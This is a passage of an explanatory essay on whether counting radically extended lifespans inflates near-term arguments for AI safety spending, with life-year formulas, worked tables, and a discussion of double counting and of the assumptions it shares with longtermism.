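# Does counting radically extended lifespans bring speculative future value into near-term arguments about AI risk?

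## Near-term and long-term reasons to reduce AI risk, and where longer lives come in

Near-term arguments for reducing the risk from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) rest on the harm to the eight billion or so people now alive, whose lives would be cut short by a catastrophe that killed everyone. Long-term arguments rest mostly on the future generations that such a catastrophe would prevent from existing. Some writers now add a consideration that is hard to place in either group. They suggest that if advanced AI goes well, it might lead to radical life extension, meaning medicine that stops or reverses ageing. People alive today would then stand to lose centuries of life in a catastrophe, rather than the few decades they could otherwise expect. Writers disagree about whether someone who distrusts arguments about the far future can consistently accept this addition.

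### The longtermist case and the person-affecting objection

According to Steele's *Longtermism* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill coined the word "longtermism" in 2017 for the idea that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad define it in roughly the same way in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). A stronger version matters more in debates about where money should go, and it is the version at issue in the dispute over longer lives. Greaves and MacAskill defend it in *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), arguing that the value of our acts depends mainly on their effects in the far future. By "far future" they mean everything from some distant date onwards, for example 100 years from now. Because this definition depends only on dates, the far future can include years that people alive today might live to see.

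The longtermist case for reducing extinction risk multiplies the number of future lives by the reduction in risk. Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figure is a hundred trillion future people, which assumes that humanity stays on Earth for a million years at about ten billion lives a century. (Their main estimate, which allows for space settlement and conscious machines, is ten billion times larger.) On the cautious figure, lowering the near-term risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point is worth a million lives. For AI, they put the chance of a catastrophe this century at 0.1% or more and suppose that $1 billion of careful spending would avert at least 1% of those cases. Every $100 then does as much good as saving 100 lives, whereas $100 of malaria nets saves about 0.025 of a life. They admit that no hard quantitative evidence supports the AI figures. *Instrumental convergence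 and power-seeking* (2026) notes that longtermists increasingly stress existential risk, and that many of them name AI as its leading source this century.

This reasoning treats a life that never begins as equivalent to a life cut short. That is the total view in population ethics, on which adding a happy person to the world is as good as adding the same welfare to an existing life. Many people find this hard to believe. Elliott Thornley's *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* illustrates the difficulty with a choice between two donations of $4,500. Giving the money to a malaria charity saves a child who goes on to live 70 more good years. Giving it to a group that works on nuclear risk raises humanity's chance of surviving the century by one in ten quadrillion, and if humanity survives, there will be a hundred quadrillion good lives. In expectation, that comes to ten lives, or 700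 years. By simple addition the nuclear donation does more good, but the child already exists, while almost all of the other beneficiaries do not and may never exist.

Those who side with the child for that reason hold a person-affecting view, on which an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone, usually someone who exists already or will exist whatever we do. The philosopher Jan Narveson described this attitude as being "neutral about making happy people". Thornley goes on to argue against such views. Versions of the view differ over who counts. Presentists count the people who exist now. Necessitarians count everyone whose existence does not depend on the choice at hand. In practice this adds few people, because, as Carl Shulman's *Person affecting views may be dominated* (2019) explains, almost anything we do soon changes which people come into existence, so nearly everyone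 not yet conceived is left out. The philosopher Michael Plant has used a view of this kind to argue for concentrating on short-run benefits to long-lived creatures that already exist.

Greaves and MacAskill accept that on such a view the absence of future generations is no loss. They reply that some AI disasters would leave a large population behind, perhaps mostly machines with moral status, and that the value of improving those lives does not depend on the total view. Longtermists seem to have moved in this direction. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* that they now give more attention to AI risks other than extinction. Calculations about longer lives, however, usually concern the simplest case, an AI catastrophe that kills everyone.

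### Three grounds for near-termism

Near-termism is any view that sets far-future effects aside, and the word covers people who disagree about much else. In 80,000 Hours' *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*, Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, called the position a "tangle of considerations", in which doubts about the total view mix with doubts about whether anyone can affect such risks or learn from the attempt. These considerations can be separated into three grounds: whom to count, when effects occur, and how good the evidence for them is.

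The person-affecting question is whom to count. Reinstein (2022), in *Can we agree on a better name than 'near-termist'?*, lists a related motive, a sense of special obligation to one's contemporaries. Someone could feel this obligation and still accept that future people matter too.

A second possible ground for near-termism is what economists call "pure time preference", which means caring less about a benefit simply because it comes later. At a rate of 3% a year, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year of life today. Greaves and MacAskill concede that even a modest positive rate would defeat their argument, and they defend a rate of zero by pointing to near-agreement among moral philosophers. Economists are more divided, and in a survey that Greaves and MacAskill cite, 38% of the specialists who responded favoured zero. Few people in effective altruism,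 the movement that much of this debate comes from, seem to base their near-termism on time preference. Alexander Berger, who led Open Philanthropy's work on global health, said in 80,000 Hours' *Alexander Berger on improving global health and wellbeing* that the position has few defenders. Riedener, in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, finds such discounting either unwarranted or too weak to block longtermism. Discounting also need not lead to near-termism. In 80,000 Hours' *Benjamin Todd on varieties of longtermism*, Todd remarks that economists weigh costs and benefits over hundreds of years, but at a steep discount, and so end up as "medium-termists".

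Berger's own case rests on the value of evidence about what works, and does not require the belief that future people matter less. A charity that hands out malaria nets can run a randomised trial, learn that a new insecticide works 20% better, and switch. Campaigners against battery cages for hens could see that they had won early victories, and they attracted more than ten times as much money. Someone who tries to shape the next thousand years may get no such feedback for a very long time, and Berger suspects that working without it reduces expected value more than people tend to assume.

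In most decisions the three grounds favour the same causes, such as malaria nets, so nobody needs to say which one they hold. They give different answers when the far future contains people who are alive now. With enough medical progress, someone now aged thirty might live through the year 2300. For a person who cares only about whom to count, that year has full weight because it is part of an existing person's life. With a 3% annual discount, it has about a three-thousandth of the weight of a year now. For someone in Berger's position, its weight depends on how good the evidence is that anyone alive now will live that long.

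### What extinction costs the living

An event that killed everyone would also be terrible on a person-affecting view. In *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (2018), Gregory Lewis tried to calculate how terrible it would be and how much it would be worth paying to make it less likely. He used life-years as the unit, where one life-year is one year of life for one person.

There were then 7.6 billion people, with a mean age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5. If everyone died tomorrow, they would lose 32.5 years each on average, or 247 billion life-years in total. Lewis calls this step naive, and it probably underestimates the loss, because people who have reached 38 can on average expect to live past 70.5. Lewis then assumed a 1% risk of extinction over the century, or one in ten thousand each year, and a project that costs $1 billion a year and reduces the existing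 risk by a hundredth. A year of spending would therefore cut that year's risk by about one in a million; Lewis's figure is 1.3 in a million. Multiplying that by 247 billion life-years gives roughly 330,000 life-years.

A billion dollars divided by 330,000 life-years is about $3,000 per life-year, but Lewis's headline result is a mean of $9,200, with a range from $1,500 to $26,000. The mean is higher because Lewis gave the model ranges of values for its inputs, and cases where the money achieves little have a very high cost per life-year, which pulls up the average. Lewis says the choice of distribution alone can change the mean by a factor of about two.

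The least certain input is how much the spending would reduce risk. Lewis adapted this estimate from a study of pandemics by Millett and Snyder-Beattie and applied it to all extinction risk. The estimate is also somewhat generous, since Greaves and MacAskill report the study's figure as $250 billion for a 1% cut in the century's risk, while Lewis's project would spend $100 billion over the same period. However, Greaves and MacAskill regard the $250 billion as very conservative.

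Readers who commented on *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* had made similar calculations. One put 245 billion quality-adjusted life-years at stake, almost exactly Lewis's total, but assumed a 7% risk by 2050 and much cheaper research. This gave a cost of about £2 per quality-adjusted life-year, though the commenter later thought the true cost should be ten to a hundred times higher. Another considered AI alone, assuming a one-in-ten chance that it kills everyone within 50 years. If $1 billion cuts that chance by a hundredth, the cost is $125 per life saved, "before considering any upside" from longer or better lives. The answers were thousands of times apart, while the loss from extinction hardly varied. Nearly all of the disagreement was about the likelihood of catastrophe and the cost of reducing it, and Lewis's cost falls in direct proportion as the assumed risk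 rises.

Lewis concluded that reducing extinction risk, at roughly $10,000 per life-year, looked like a good buy. It looked better than extra healthcare spending in rich countries but probably not the best option, since the best global health programmes save life-years for less. Lewis added that we should be suspicious if it did turn out to be the best, though the idea would not be outlandish for someone who thinks extinction particularly likely. The estimate also applies to only a single year of spending. If only people who exist now count, the same billion spent in 2028 buys less, because some of them will have died and their successors count for little. Lewis contrasts this with a view that counts whoever will necessarily exist, on which a bomb with a thousand-year timer still harms its victims.

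By 2022 some people who worked on AI risk were saying outright that they could justify the work without appealing to future generations. In the discussion under Reinstein's post, Neel Nanda wrote that the argument holds for someone who cares only about people alive today and shares beliefs common in the field. Peter Wildeford pointed out that the labels had become odd, since some longtermists feared that everyone might die within 15 years while so-called near-termists were funding deworming programmes that pay off over 20 to 50. Nobody in that exchange relied on longer lives. Lewis had mentioned them four years earlier, in a list of benefits that the estimate left out, noting that some survivors might enjoy "extremely long and happy lives", but did not put a number on this.

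### Where longer lives come in

Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which deliberately considers only existing people, compares a remaining life expectancy of 40 years without superintelligent AI to about 1,400 years with it. Replacing Lewis's 32.5 years with a figure that large makes the loss from an AI catastrophe far greater, even though the number of people, the risk and the cost of reducing it stay the same. The larger figure depends on what can be called the long-life assumption: that success with AI would give radical life extension to many people alive today.

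One objection is that the long-life assumption requires the same kind of speculation that leads many people to reject longtermism, since it depends on technology that nobody has built and on good conditions lasting for centuries. Greaves and MacAskill sympathize with the worry that tiny credences in "highly speculative scenarios" might drive the longtermist case, which is partly why they also use cautious figures. Defenders can reply that everyone whose extra years are counted is already alive, and that a person-affecting view gives no reason to leave out the part of an existing person's life that falls after 2126. Another objection is double counting, which means counting one benefit twice or treating one premise as two independent reasons. Someone might, for instance, count the centuries that people would lose in a catastrophe and then add, as a further reason for safety work, the centuries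 they would gain if AI went well, although these are the same centuries.

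## What longer lives add to the sum, and how a benefit gets counted twice

The amount that longer lives add to the sum depends on three quantities. Let R be the remaining life expectancy of an average living person without life extension, L that person's life expectancy with it, and p the chance that the person gets L if there is no AI catastrophe. L attracts the most attention because the figures for it are so large. Those figures come from simple arithmetic on today's death rates and are not evidence that medicine can stop ageing.

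### How long a life without ageing would last

People who did not age would still die in accidents, from violence and of some infections. Their lifespans can be estimated from the mortality hazard, a person's chance of dying in a given year, which climbs steeply with age in real populations. If medicine held the hazard constant at m, the chance of still being alive after t years would be about e^(−mt). Adding up those chances over all future years gives an average remaining life of 1/m, so someone with a constant 1% chance of dying each year would live another 100 years on average.

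Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* bases m on healthy people aged 20 to 25 in rich countries, who die at a rate of 0.05% to 0.08% a year, mostly from external causes. At 0.07%, the average lifespan is roughly 1,400 years. Gustafsson and Kosonen's *Prudential Longtermism* uses the 2019 death rate of Americans aged 30 and 31, which was 0.13%, and gets about 770 years. The results differ by more than 600 years because the death rates differ by six deaths a year per ten thousand people.

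Both figures are averages, and a minority of very long lives pulls them up. Gustafsson and Kosonen calculate that at a hazard of 0.13%, a person has a 27% chance of surviving for 1,000 years and a 0.00022% chance of surviving for 10,000. Half of all people would die within about 530 years at that hazard, and within about 970 years at Bostrom's 0.07%.

The calculation also assumes that the hazard stays constant for many centuries. Bostrom thinks this is conservative, since advanced AI might prevent accidents, infections and suicides as well as ageing. Gustafsson and Kosonen point out that their figure leaves out wars and global catastrophes, and any such risk that persisted after advanced AI arrived would lower L. R is much less open to dispute. Bostrom subtracts the world's median age, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of about 73 and rounds the result to 40.

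### Expected years lost per person

Suppose an AI catastrophe kills everyone now. With probability p, an average person would otherwise have had L years left, and with probability 1 − p only R. The expected loss per person is therefore

(1 − p)R + pL

which is the same as R + p(L − R), the ordinary years plus a share p of the extra ones. The table uses R = 40.

| Chance of a longer life (p) | Years lost if L = 1,400 | Share due to life extension if L = 1,400 | Years lost if L = 770 | Years lost if L = 60 |
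|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 54 | 25% | 47 | 40 |
| 3% | 81 | 50% | 62 | 41 |
| 10% | 176 | 77% | 113 | 42 |
| 50% | 720 | 94% | 405 | 50 |
| 100% | 1,400 | 97% | 770 | 60 |

For eight billion people, the total loss is 320 billion life-years without life extension and about 1.4 trillion with it, if p is 10% and L is 1,400.

Life extension supplies more than half of the loss once p(L − R) is larger than R. This happens when p passes 2.9% if L is 1,400 years, and 5.5% if L is 770. So for someone who sees even a one-in-thirty chance of living 1,400 years, about half of the near-term stakes come from a treatment that does not yet exist. As p rises further, pL accounts for nearly everything, so halving L from 1,400 to 700 years matters about as much as halving p from 10% to 5%.

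Gustafsson and Kosonen do a similar calculation to find when the years would occur, treating the next 100 years as the short term. If anti-ageing medicine works for a person, that person can expect 93.7 years of life in the next century and about 675 after it. If it does not work, they assume 50 more years, the life expectancy of a 30-year-old American, all within the century. Once the chance that it works exceeds 8%, more than half of the person's expected years lie over a century away. With Bostrom's figures of 40 and 1,400, the threshold falls to about 3%. So most of the years at stake fall in what Greaves and MacAskill call the far future at roughly the level of p where life extension starts to account for most of the loss, although everyone who would live those years is alive today.

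### How a modest gain or a discount rate changes the result

Bostrom also tries L = 60, for a case in which AI improves medicine but doesn't change the underlying processes of ageing. The loss is then at most 1.5 times the ordinary 40 years, even if p is 100%. At p = 10% it is 42 years, and the 2-year difference is smaller than the uncertainty about R alone. Twenty extra years of life would be extraordinary by the standards of medical history, but they would barely change the near-term case for reducing AI risk, which would change greatly only with something close to a cure for ageing.

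Some estimates reach 60 years with no help from AI. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2026, starts from 42.7 remaining years per person. Its middle scenario adds about 15 more because life expectancy has risen by 20 years over the past 60. That trend would continue without advanced AI, so anyone who accepts it should include it in R as well as L, which would lower the multiplier L/R.

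Pure time preference has a larger effect. In the constant-hazard model, a discount rate of ρ a year acts like an added chance of dying, so discounted life expectancy is 1/(m + ρ) instead of 1/m. At 3%, someone with 40 years left has 1/(0.025 + 0.03), or 18.2, discounted years, and someone with 1,400 years left has 1/(0.0007 + 0.03), or 32.6. The multiplier falls from 35 to about 1.8. A larger L could not restore the original multiplier, because even a person who never died would have only 33.3 discounted years. At 1.5%, which Bostrom uses as a low rate, the multiplier is about 2.5.

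The 1.8 multiplier is a little high because it assumes a constant hazard. That gives people today the same chance of dying at 35 as at 85, whereas most deaths come late. If everyone had exactly 40 years left, they would have 23.3 years after discounting at 3%, and the multiplier would be 1.4. For someone who discounts at that rate, the long-life assumption hardly changes the near-term case. Few effective altruists discount this way, so this point applies mainly to economists and policymakers who do.

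In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) found a similar sensitivity in an economic model. He asked how large a one-off risk of extinction a society should accept in return for AI that makes people limitlessly rich and halves their death rate, raising their average lifespan from 100 years to 200. For moderately risk-averse people, the acceptable risk was about 30% with an annual discount rate, net of births, of 1%. Lowering that rate to −0.45% raised the acceptable risk to 91%. Without any gain in lifespan, the same change cut the acceptable risk from 7% to 3%, because the society then had more to lose and little more to gain.

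A person could also reject the assumption that every extra year is worth as much as the last. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, although the gamble breaks even in life-years. Bostrom therefore uses a utility function with a curvature of 0.26, a typical value from health economics, which makes a life 35 times as long worth about 14 times as much before any discounting. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, years beyond about seventy add little, so the multiplier is close to one. Bostrom rejects this view, suspecting that its appeal depends on the illness and loneliness that now come with old age, which a cure for ageing would presumably remove.

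### One ledger for three outcomes

The formula gives the loss from a catastrophe, but a project to reduce AI risk changes the probabilities of several outcomes. The safest way to value the project is to list the outcomes, assign each a number of years per person, and compare the expected total with and without the project. In the simplest version, an average person has 40 years left if nobody builds advanced AI, 1,400 if AI succeeds and brings life extension, and none if there is an AI catastrophe. The probabilities in this example are illustrative.

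| Outcome | Years left per person | Chance without the project | Chance with the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advanced AI | 40 | 60% | 60% |
| AI success | 1,400 | 30% | 31% |
| AI catastrophe | 0 | 10% | 9% |
| Expected years per person | | 444 | 458 |

The project is worth 14 years per person, which is one percentage point of 1,400. The entry for catastrophe stays at zero. Subtracting the deaths as well would count them twice, because the lower total already includes them.

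The gain depends on which outcome replaces the averted catastrophe. In the table, the project makes a dangerous system safe, so the percentage point moves from catastrophe to success. If the project instead kept that system from being built, the point would move to the row without advanced AI and would add only 0.4 years, or less if the same measure also prevented some successes. So p should be the chance of a long life in the worlds that the project saves, which can differ from a person's overall chance. In this example, a survivor has a one-in-three chance of living in a world where AI has succeeded, but p is close to 100% for technical safety work.

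There is some reason to expect a higher p in the worlds where catastrophe was possible. Jones remarks that the benefits and dangers of AI are correlated, since a system capable of transforming living standards is also the kind most likely to pose an existential risk. *The standard case for delaying AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that any AI advanced enough to threaten humanity would almost certainly be powerful enough to transform medicine. But p depends on more than capability, because the treatments must also arrive in time and reach everyone. A fuller accounting would also include the outcome where AI harms nobody but fails to cure ageing, worth perhaps 40 to 60 years.

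Bostrom's *Optimal Timing* and Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* both treat a catastrophe as the loss of the value of life after AI, and neither subtracts a separate penalty for it. Bostrom's simplest rule compares never launching superintelligence, which gives 40 expected years of life, with launching it at once at a risk x of killing everyone, which gives (1 − x) × 1,400. Launching gives more expected years as long as x is below about 97%. Jones likewise multiplies the whole value of life after AI, including the longer lifespans, by the chance of surviving its arrival.

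*What is the expected value of working on AI safety*, a 2026 estimate on the Effective Altruism Forum, also divides the future into three cases, but does so to compare safety research with donations to charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell. Its author, a first-year university student, reasons that if AI goes well soon, most children saved from malaria would have been saved anyway, so a donation keeps only about 10% of its value. In a catastrophe it keeps about 3%, because the child dies a couple of years later. If artificial general intelligence has not arrived, it keeps its full value. Weighting the three cases by 28.5%, 0.2% and 71.3% leaves the donation with about 74% of its face value.

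The author then counts the people whom safety research might save, including future generations, but does not assume longer lives for any of them, which avoids double counting. Anyone who added L to the estimate would also have to ask whether a child saved from malaria might live to benefit from the same medicine. The main result, equivalent to donations of about $5 million a year, is less reliable than the method. The author had attributed a 0.75% chance of AI catastrophe to a group of forecasters whose actual figure was 25%, and now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

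### Counting the same years as a loss and as a gain

In the simplest form of double counting, an advocate of the project in the table might say that it lowers the chance of everyone losing 1,400 years by one percentage point, which is worth 14 years each. The advocate might then add that it raises the chance of a cure for ageing by one point, which is worth 13.6 years each because a cure would give each person 1,360 more years. The total of 27.6 years is nearly twice the correct figure.

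The advocate can correct this by counting the 14 years once, as lives saved, and leaving out the cure. Or the advocate can list the benefits separately, using R for the ordinary lives that the project saves and L − R for the extra years that the survivors gain. That gives 0.4 years plus 13.6, which is again 14. Using R for the lives saved and all of L for the gain is a smaller mistake, since it gives 14.4 years and overstates the total by only 3%.

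Lewis's estimate in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* avoids this double counting. Its figure of 32.5 years lost per person includes no life extension, so the longer lives that Lewis lists as a possible further benefit can be added to it. The reader who put the cost of saving a life through AI safety at $125 before considering any upside could add the extra years for the same reason. Someone who uses either figure but has already replaced R with L can't add those years again. People are more likely to make this mistake when they combine estimates or list reasons in prose than when they work within a formula, because "eight billion deaths" and "an end to ageing" look like separate items.

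Double counting can be even harder to notice in a monetary estimate. American government agencies value a life at around $10 million, which Jones converts to about $250,000 for each of 40 remaining years. If someone applied that yearly value to 1,400 years, each life would be worth $350 million, a figure that already includes the benefit of a cure for ageing. Adding the cure's economic value to the value of the lives saved would then count that benefit twice, even though no life-years appear in the final sum.

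### Leaving out the chance that longer lives arrive

A different error is to count the benefit in full in worlds where it may never arrive. An estimate that uses L for every world without a catastrophe implicitly sets p to 100%. If L is 1,400 years and the true p is 50%, this nearly doubles the loss, from 720 years to 1,400. The estimated loss is about eight times too large if p is 10%, and about 26 times if p is 1%.

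The high scenario in *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* is an extreme example, in which everyone gets life extension and lives until the heat death of the universe, about 10^100 years from now, while the population grows by 2% a year. The scenario includes no probability that any of this happens. The sum is too large for the author's calculator, and the author sensibly drops it. Multiplying by a small probability would not have solved the problem, since a one-in-a-trillion chance of 10^100 years is still worth 10^88 years. The scenario implies a mortality hazard of about one in 10^100 a year, and an estimate with a realistic hazard cannot grow this large.

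The scenarios the author keeps assume no life extension, so the spread in their results comes from other inputs. The low scenario counts only people alive today, with 40 years left each. It assumes that extinction would happen in 30 years, when a quarter of those years remain, and that 10,000 researchers working for 20 years have a 1% chance of cutting the risk by one percentage point. Each researcher then saves about 40 years of life per year of work, or roughly one life. In the middle scenario, extinction would happen in ten years, and 2,500 researchers working for five years have a 50% chance of cutting the risk by five percentage points. Each researcher then saves about a million years of life per year of work, 25,000 times as much. Nearly a fifth of the life-years in the middle scenario belong to people not yet born, so it is not a pure near-term estimate. Longer lives would widen the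 range further.

Bostrom also sets p to 100%, but openly, as a supposition about what successful superintelligence would do. The first result in *Optimal Timing*, the simple rule's 97% limit on acceptable risk, depends on this assumption. The limit falls to 94% if p is 50%, to 77% if p is 10%, and to 25% if p is 1%, so it stays high for anyone who puts p at 10% or more.

*A general framework for evaluating aging research*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also gives a conditional estimate. According to the post, bringing forward "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medicine adds more than a year to life expectancy every year, by one year would save 36.5 million lives worth 1,000 quality-adjusted life-years (years weighted for health) each. The figure assumes that escape velocity comes and that everyone who would have died that year benefits, so anyone who uses it in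 a calculation about AI has to multiply it by the chance of both. The post treats raising the probability of escape velocity and spreading the treatments faster as further sources of impact.

Gustafsson and Kosonen handle p, the probability that anti-ageing works, most explicitly. They include it in the inequality, define "works" as successful use by the person in question, and give that person the ordinary 50 years otherwise. They say they are not claiming that any form of life extension is likely. Jones instead reports results with and without the fall in mortality. For moderately risk-averse people and 10% annual growth, the acceptable extinction risk is 4.9% without it and 29% with it, and readers can place their own probability between the two cases.

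### Adding cured diseases to longer lives

Writers who describe what AI might do for medicine usually mention particular diseases as well as ageing. Bostrom's examples include regrowing the neurons lost to Alzheimer's disease and destroying tumours without side effects. Adding these cures to an estimate of L would mostly count the same benefit twice, because the 1,400 years are already based on the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds, who do not die of Alzheimer's disease and rarely die of cancer.

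Counting a benefit twice distorts a small estimate of life extension more than a large one. Suppose curing ageing would add 1,360 years to the average life, including 20 from curing the major diseases. Someone who added those 20 years again would report a gain of 1,380, an error of under 2%. But if AI only raises life expectancy from 40 to 60 more years, and does so by curing diseases, counting the cures and the longer lives separately turns a gain of 20 years into one of 40.

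Adding up the years each cure would provide alone does not give their combined gain. In the constant-hazard model, a person with a remaining life expectancy of 40 years has a 2.5% chance of dying each year. Removing a cause of death that accounts for half a percentage point raises remaining life expectancy to 50 years, a gain of ten. Removing a second cause of the same size raises it to about 67, a gain of almost 17. Each cure adds more years when competing causes of death have already been removed. A careful estimate therefore adds up the changes in the hazard before converting the result to years.

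Health during those years is a separate benefit, because a count of years leaves out what someone gains by living to 75 without arthritis or dementia. Bostrom includes it by multiplying the years before and after AI by a quality weight for each period. If later life is twice as good, 1,400 years count as 2,800 years of present quality. This is correct as long as nobody then adds the relief of disease again. *A general framework for evaluating aging research* already adjusts its 1,000 years per life for quality, so the disability that treatment prevents in those same people should not be added as an extra item. Wider economic effects, such as lower spending on care, could be added.

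### Treating two connected arguments as independent

A subtler form of double counting treats the same benefit as two separate reasons to act. Someone might say that reducing AI risk is a good idea whether or not future generations count, since the long-term and near-term cases both support it. That is reasonable if the near-term case relies on ordinary lifespans, as it does in Jones (2025). If each existing life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of American economic output per head. If the risk falls within the next two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year on reducing it could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. Someone sceptical of both longtermism and life extension could accept this argument.

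Once p passes about 3%, longer lives supply most of the near-term stakes. The near-term case then depends largely on AI going very well and on good conditions lasting for centuries, as many of the larger longtermist estimates do. If that shared premise fails, so does most of both cases. Suppose someone gives the shared premise a 20% chance and gives a 50% chance to the separate premise that each argument also needs. For the long-term case, the separate premise might be that future people count fully, and for the near-term case, that the new medicine reaches people alive now. Each argument then has a 10% chance of being sound. If the arguments were independent, the chance that at least one was sound would be 19%. Because they share a premise, it is 15%.

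The overlap is only partial, since Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figure of a hundred trillion future lives requires no cure for ageing. A longtermist who relies on it has a reason that the near-termist lacks, but adds little by also counting longer lives. If eight billion people each gain 1,360 years, the total is about 11 trillion life-years. A hundred trillion future lives of 73 years each come to more than 7,000 trillion, so longer lives for the present generation would raise the longtermist total by about 0.15%.

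Even that small addition may be partly counted twice. In Jones's example, the number of births each year is fixed, so doubling everyone's lifespan doubles the number of people alive at any time. The same gain can be described as longer lives or as a larger population, and a population forecast that already allows for medical progress includes it. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* adds living and future people to reach about 90 billion, which is legitimate because the two groups are different people. Counting a living person's years after 2126 and then including that person in the next century's population would count the same years twice.

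*An analogy between longtermism and lifespan extension*, a post on LessWrong, compares the two arguments. A longtermist gives up present benefits for the sake of many possible future generations. By the same reasoning, someone who might live for thousands of years, in much better conditions than today's, should sacrifice a great deal now to improve the odds of doing so. Both arguments multiply a modest change in probability by a very large future value. Someone persuaded by both may therefore have accepted the same reasoning twice, and evidence against it should lower their confidence in both.

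The two cases can also support different policies, so it is even harder to treat one as confirming the other. *The standard case for delaying AI* says that delays to medical progress are negligible in the long-term argument, compared with the loss of all future generations, but could be fatal for people alive now. The post concludes that someone who puts the risk of extinction below about 15% has a personal interest in faster AI. On that view, longer lives weaken the case for slowing AI down, even though in the ledger above they multiply the value of making it safe.

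## Which assumptions the argument shares with longtermism

People alive today can gain centuries of life from advanced AI only if six things are true. The arrival of advanced AI has to go well. Ageing has to be treatable, the treatments have to come within the lifetimes of today's adults, and most people have to be able to get them. The yearly risk of death then has to stay very low for centuries, and the longer lives have to be worth living. Treatability, timing and access determine p, the chance of getting the longer life, and the yearly risk of death after that determines its length, L.

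The longtermist case depends on humanity surviving, and then on a long period of low risk, a good future and a great many future people.

| Assumption | For living people to gain centuries | For the longtermist case | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause a catastrophe, and safety work makes one less likely | Needed | Needed, if the money goes to AI | Shared |
| Advanced AI goes well | Needed, because AI brings the medicine | Survival is enough, with or without advanced AI | Stronger in the near-term argument |
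| Ageing is treatable, in time and for most people | Needed | Not needed | Near-term argument only |
| The risk of catastrophe stays low | For centuries | For thousands or millions of years | Shared, but far weaker in the near-term argument |
| Life is good | For people who already exist | For future generations | Partly shared |
| Many people will live in the future, and adding them is good | Not needed | Usually needed | Longtermism only |

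Both arguments assume that advanced AI might kill or disempower everyone. The usual reasoning is that power helps with almost any goal, so capable AI systems will seek it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad objects that a catastrophe requires much more than this, because the systems would have to pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help most people with most of their goals, but few rob banks to get it. If the objection is convincing, it lowers the near-term and long-term estimates in the same proportion, so it gives no reason to accept one argument and reject the other.

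The assumptions about medicine appear only in the near-term argument, and their probabilities multiply. At 50% each for treatability, timing and access, p is 12.5%, well above the roughly 3% at which longer lives make up half of the near-term stakes. At 20% each, p is 0.8%, and a life expectancy of 1,400 years adds about 11 years to the ordinary 40. Timing and access could fail even if the biology works. Gustafsson and Kosonen cite a warning that treatments may have to start at a very young age, which would rule out people who are already adults. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves aside which countries and people would benefit most.

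The near-term argument assumes less than longtermism does about whether life will be good. *Should longtermists recommend hastening* considers decision theories that give extra weight to the worst outcomes. These theories do not recommend longtermist projects, and some even favour hastening human extinction, which many readers will take as a reason to reject the longtermist's theory of value. The near-term argument only has to assume that people now alive would enjoy more years, and those who didn't could presumably decline the treatment. Gustafsson and Kosonen discuss the philosopher Larry Temkin's worry that a very long life might become dull, since his favourite rock music no longer gives him much pleasure, and they advise him to try some new music.

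### Why a high risk can make prevention less valuable

Both arguments assume low risk, but they need that assumption to very different degrees. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, starts from the view that humanity faces a high risk of catastrophe this century. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk at one in six by 2100, and participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks gave a median estimate of 19% for extinction by the same date. Thorstad argues that such figures often weaken the longtermist case for spending on prevention, though most people would take them as a reason to spend more.

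The argument uses a simple model developed by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. It assumes that every century of human existence has the same value v and the same extinction risk r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, which equals the value of four centuries at a risk of 20% per century and nearly a thousand centuries at 0.1%.

If a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks unchanged, the chance that it averts an extinction is f × r. Averting one gives humanity the present century and whatever it can expect afterwards, worth v/r in total. The project's expected value is therefore f × v, which doesn't depend on r. A higher risk gives the project more to avert, but it also leaves a shorter expected future to save. Halving a 20% risk is therefore worth the same as halving a 2% risk, which is half a century of human life. If the project instead removes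 a fixed number of percentage points, it is worth less when the risk is higher. Removing one point is worth half a century when the risk is 2% and a twentieth of a century when it is 20%.

Longtermists can escape this result if risk is high now but will soon fall sharply, which Thorstad, following the astronomer Carl Sagan, calls the time of perils hypothesis. Thorstad considers a 20% risk per century and a project that cuts this century's risk by a tenth. If the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then drops to 0.1% a century, the project is worth 16 centuries of human life. It is worth 1.6 centuries if the later risk is 1%, and 0.4 if the later risk is 0.1% but the danger lasts 20 centuries. *High risk, low reward*, a later version of the paper, uses one person's risk of death to show why duration matters. Someone who faces a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend, and a long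 happy life afterwards, should spend heavily on surviving the weekend. If the danger lasted all year, that person would almost certainly die whatever they spent, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

Thorstad considers three reasons to expect a sharp fall in risk and finds each inconclusive. First, humanity might become wiser, but the familiar trends towards cooperation and patience look too modest to cut risk by a factor of thousands. Second, richer societies might spend more on safety, as the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner has modelled, but his model treats consumption as the source of danger, while pessimists mostly fear new technology. Third, settling other planets would protect against asteroids, but they contribute little to the total risk. Ord puts all natural risks together at one in ten thousand per century. An engineered disease or a hostile AI could probably reach Mars.

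Someone could object that the constant-risk model describes AI badly. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes transition risks from dangers such as nuclear war, whose total risk grows with the length of exposure. Superintelligent AI might kill everyone when it arrives, but if humanity survives that period, the danger may not return. A high transition risk does not shorten the future of those who survive it, so it makes prevention more valuable.

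### What later risks do to a single life

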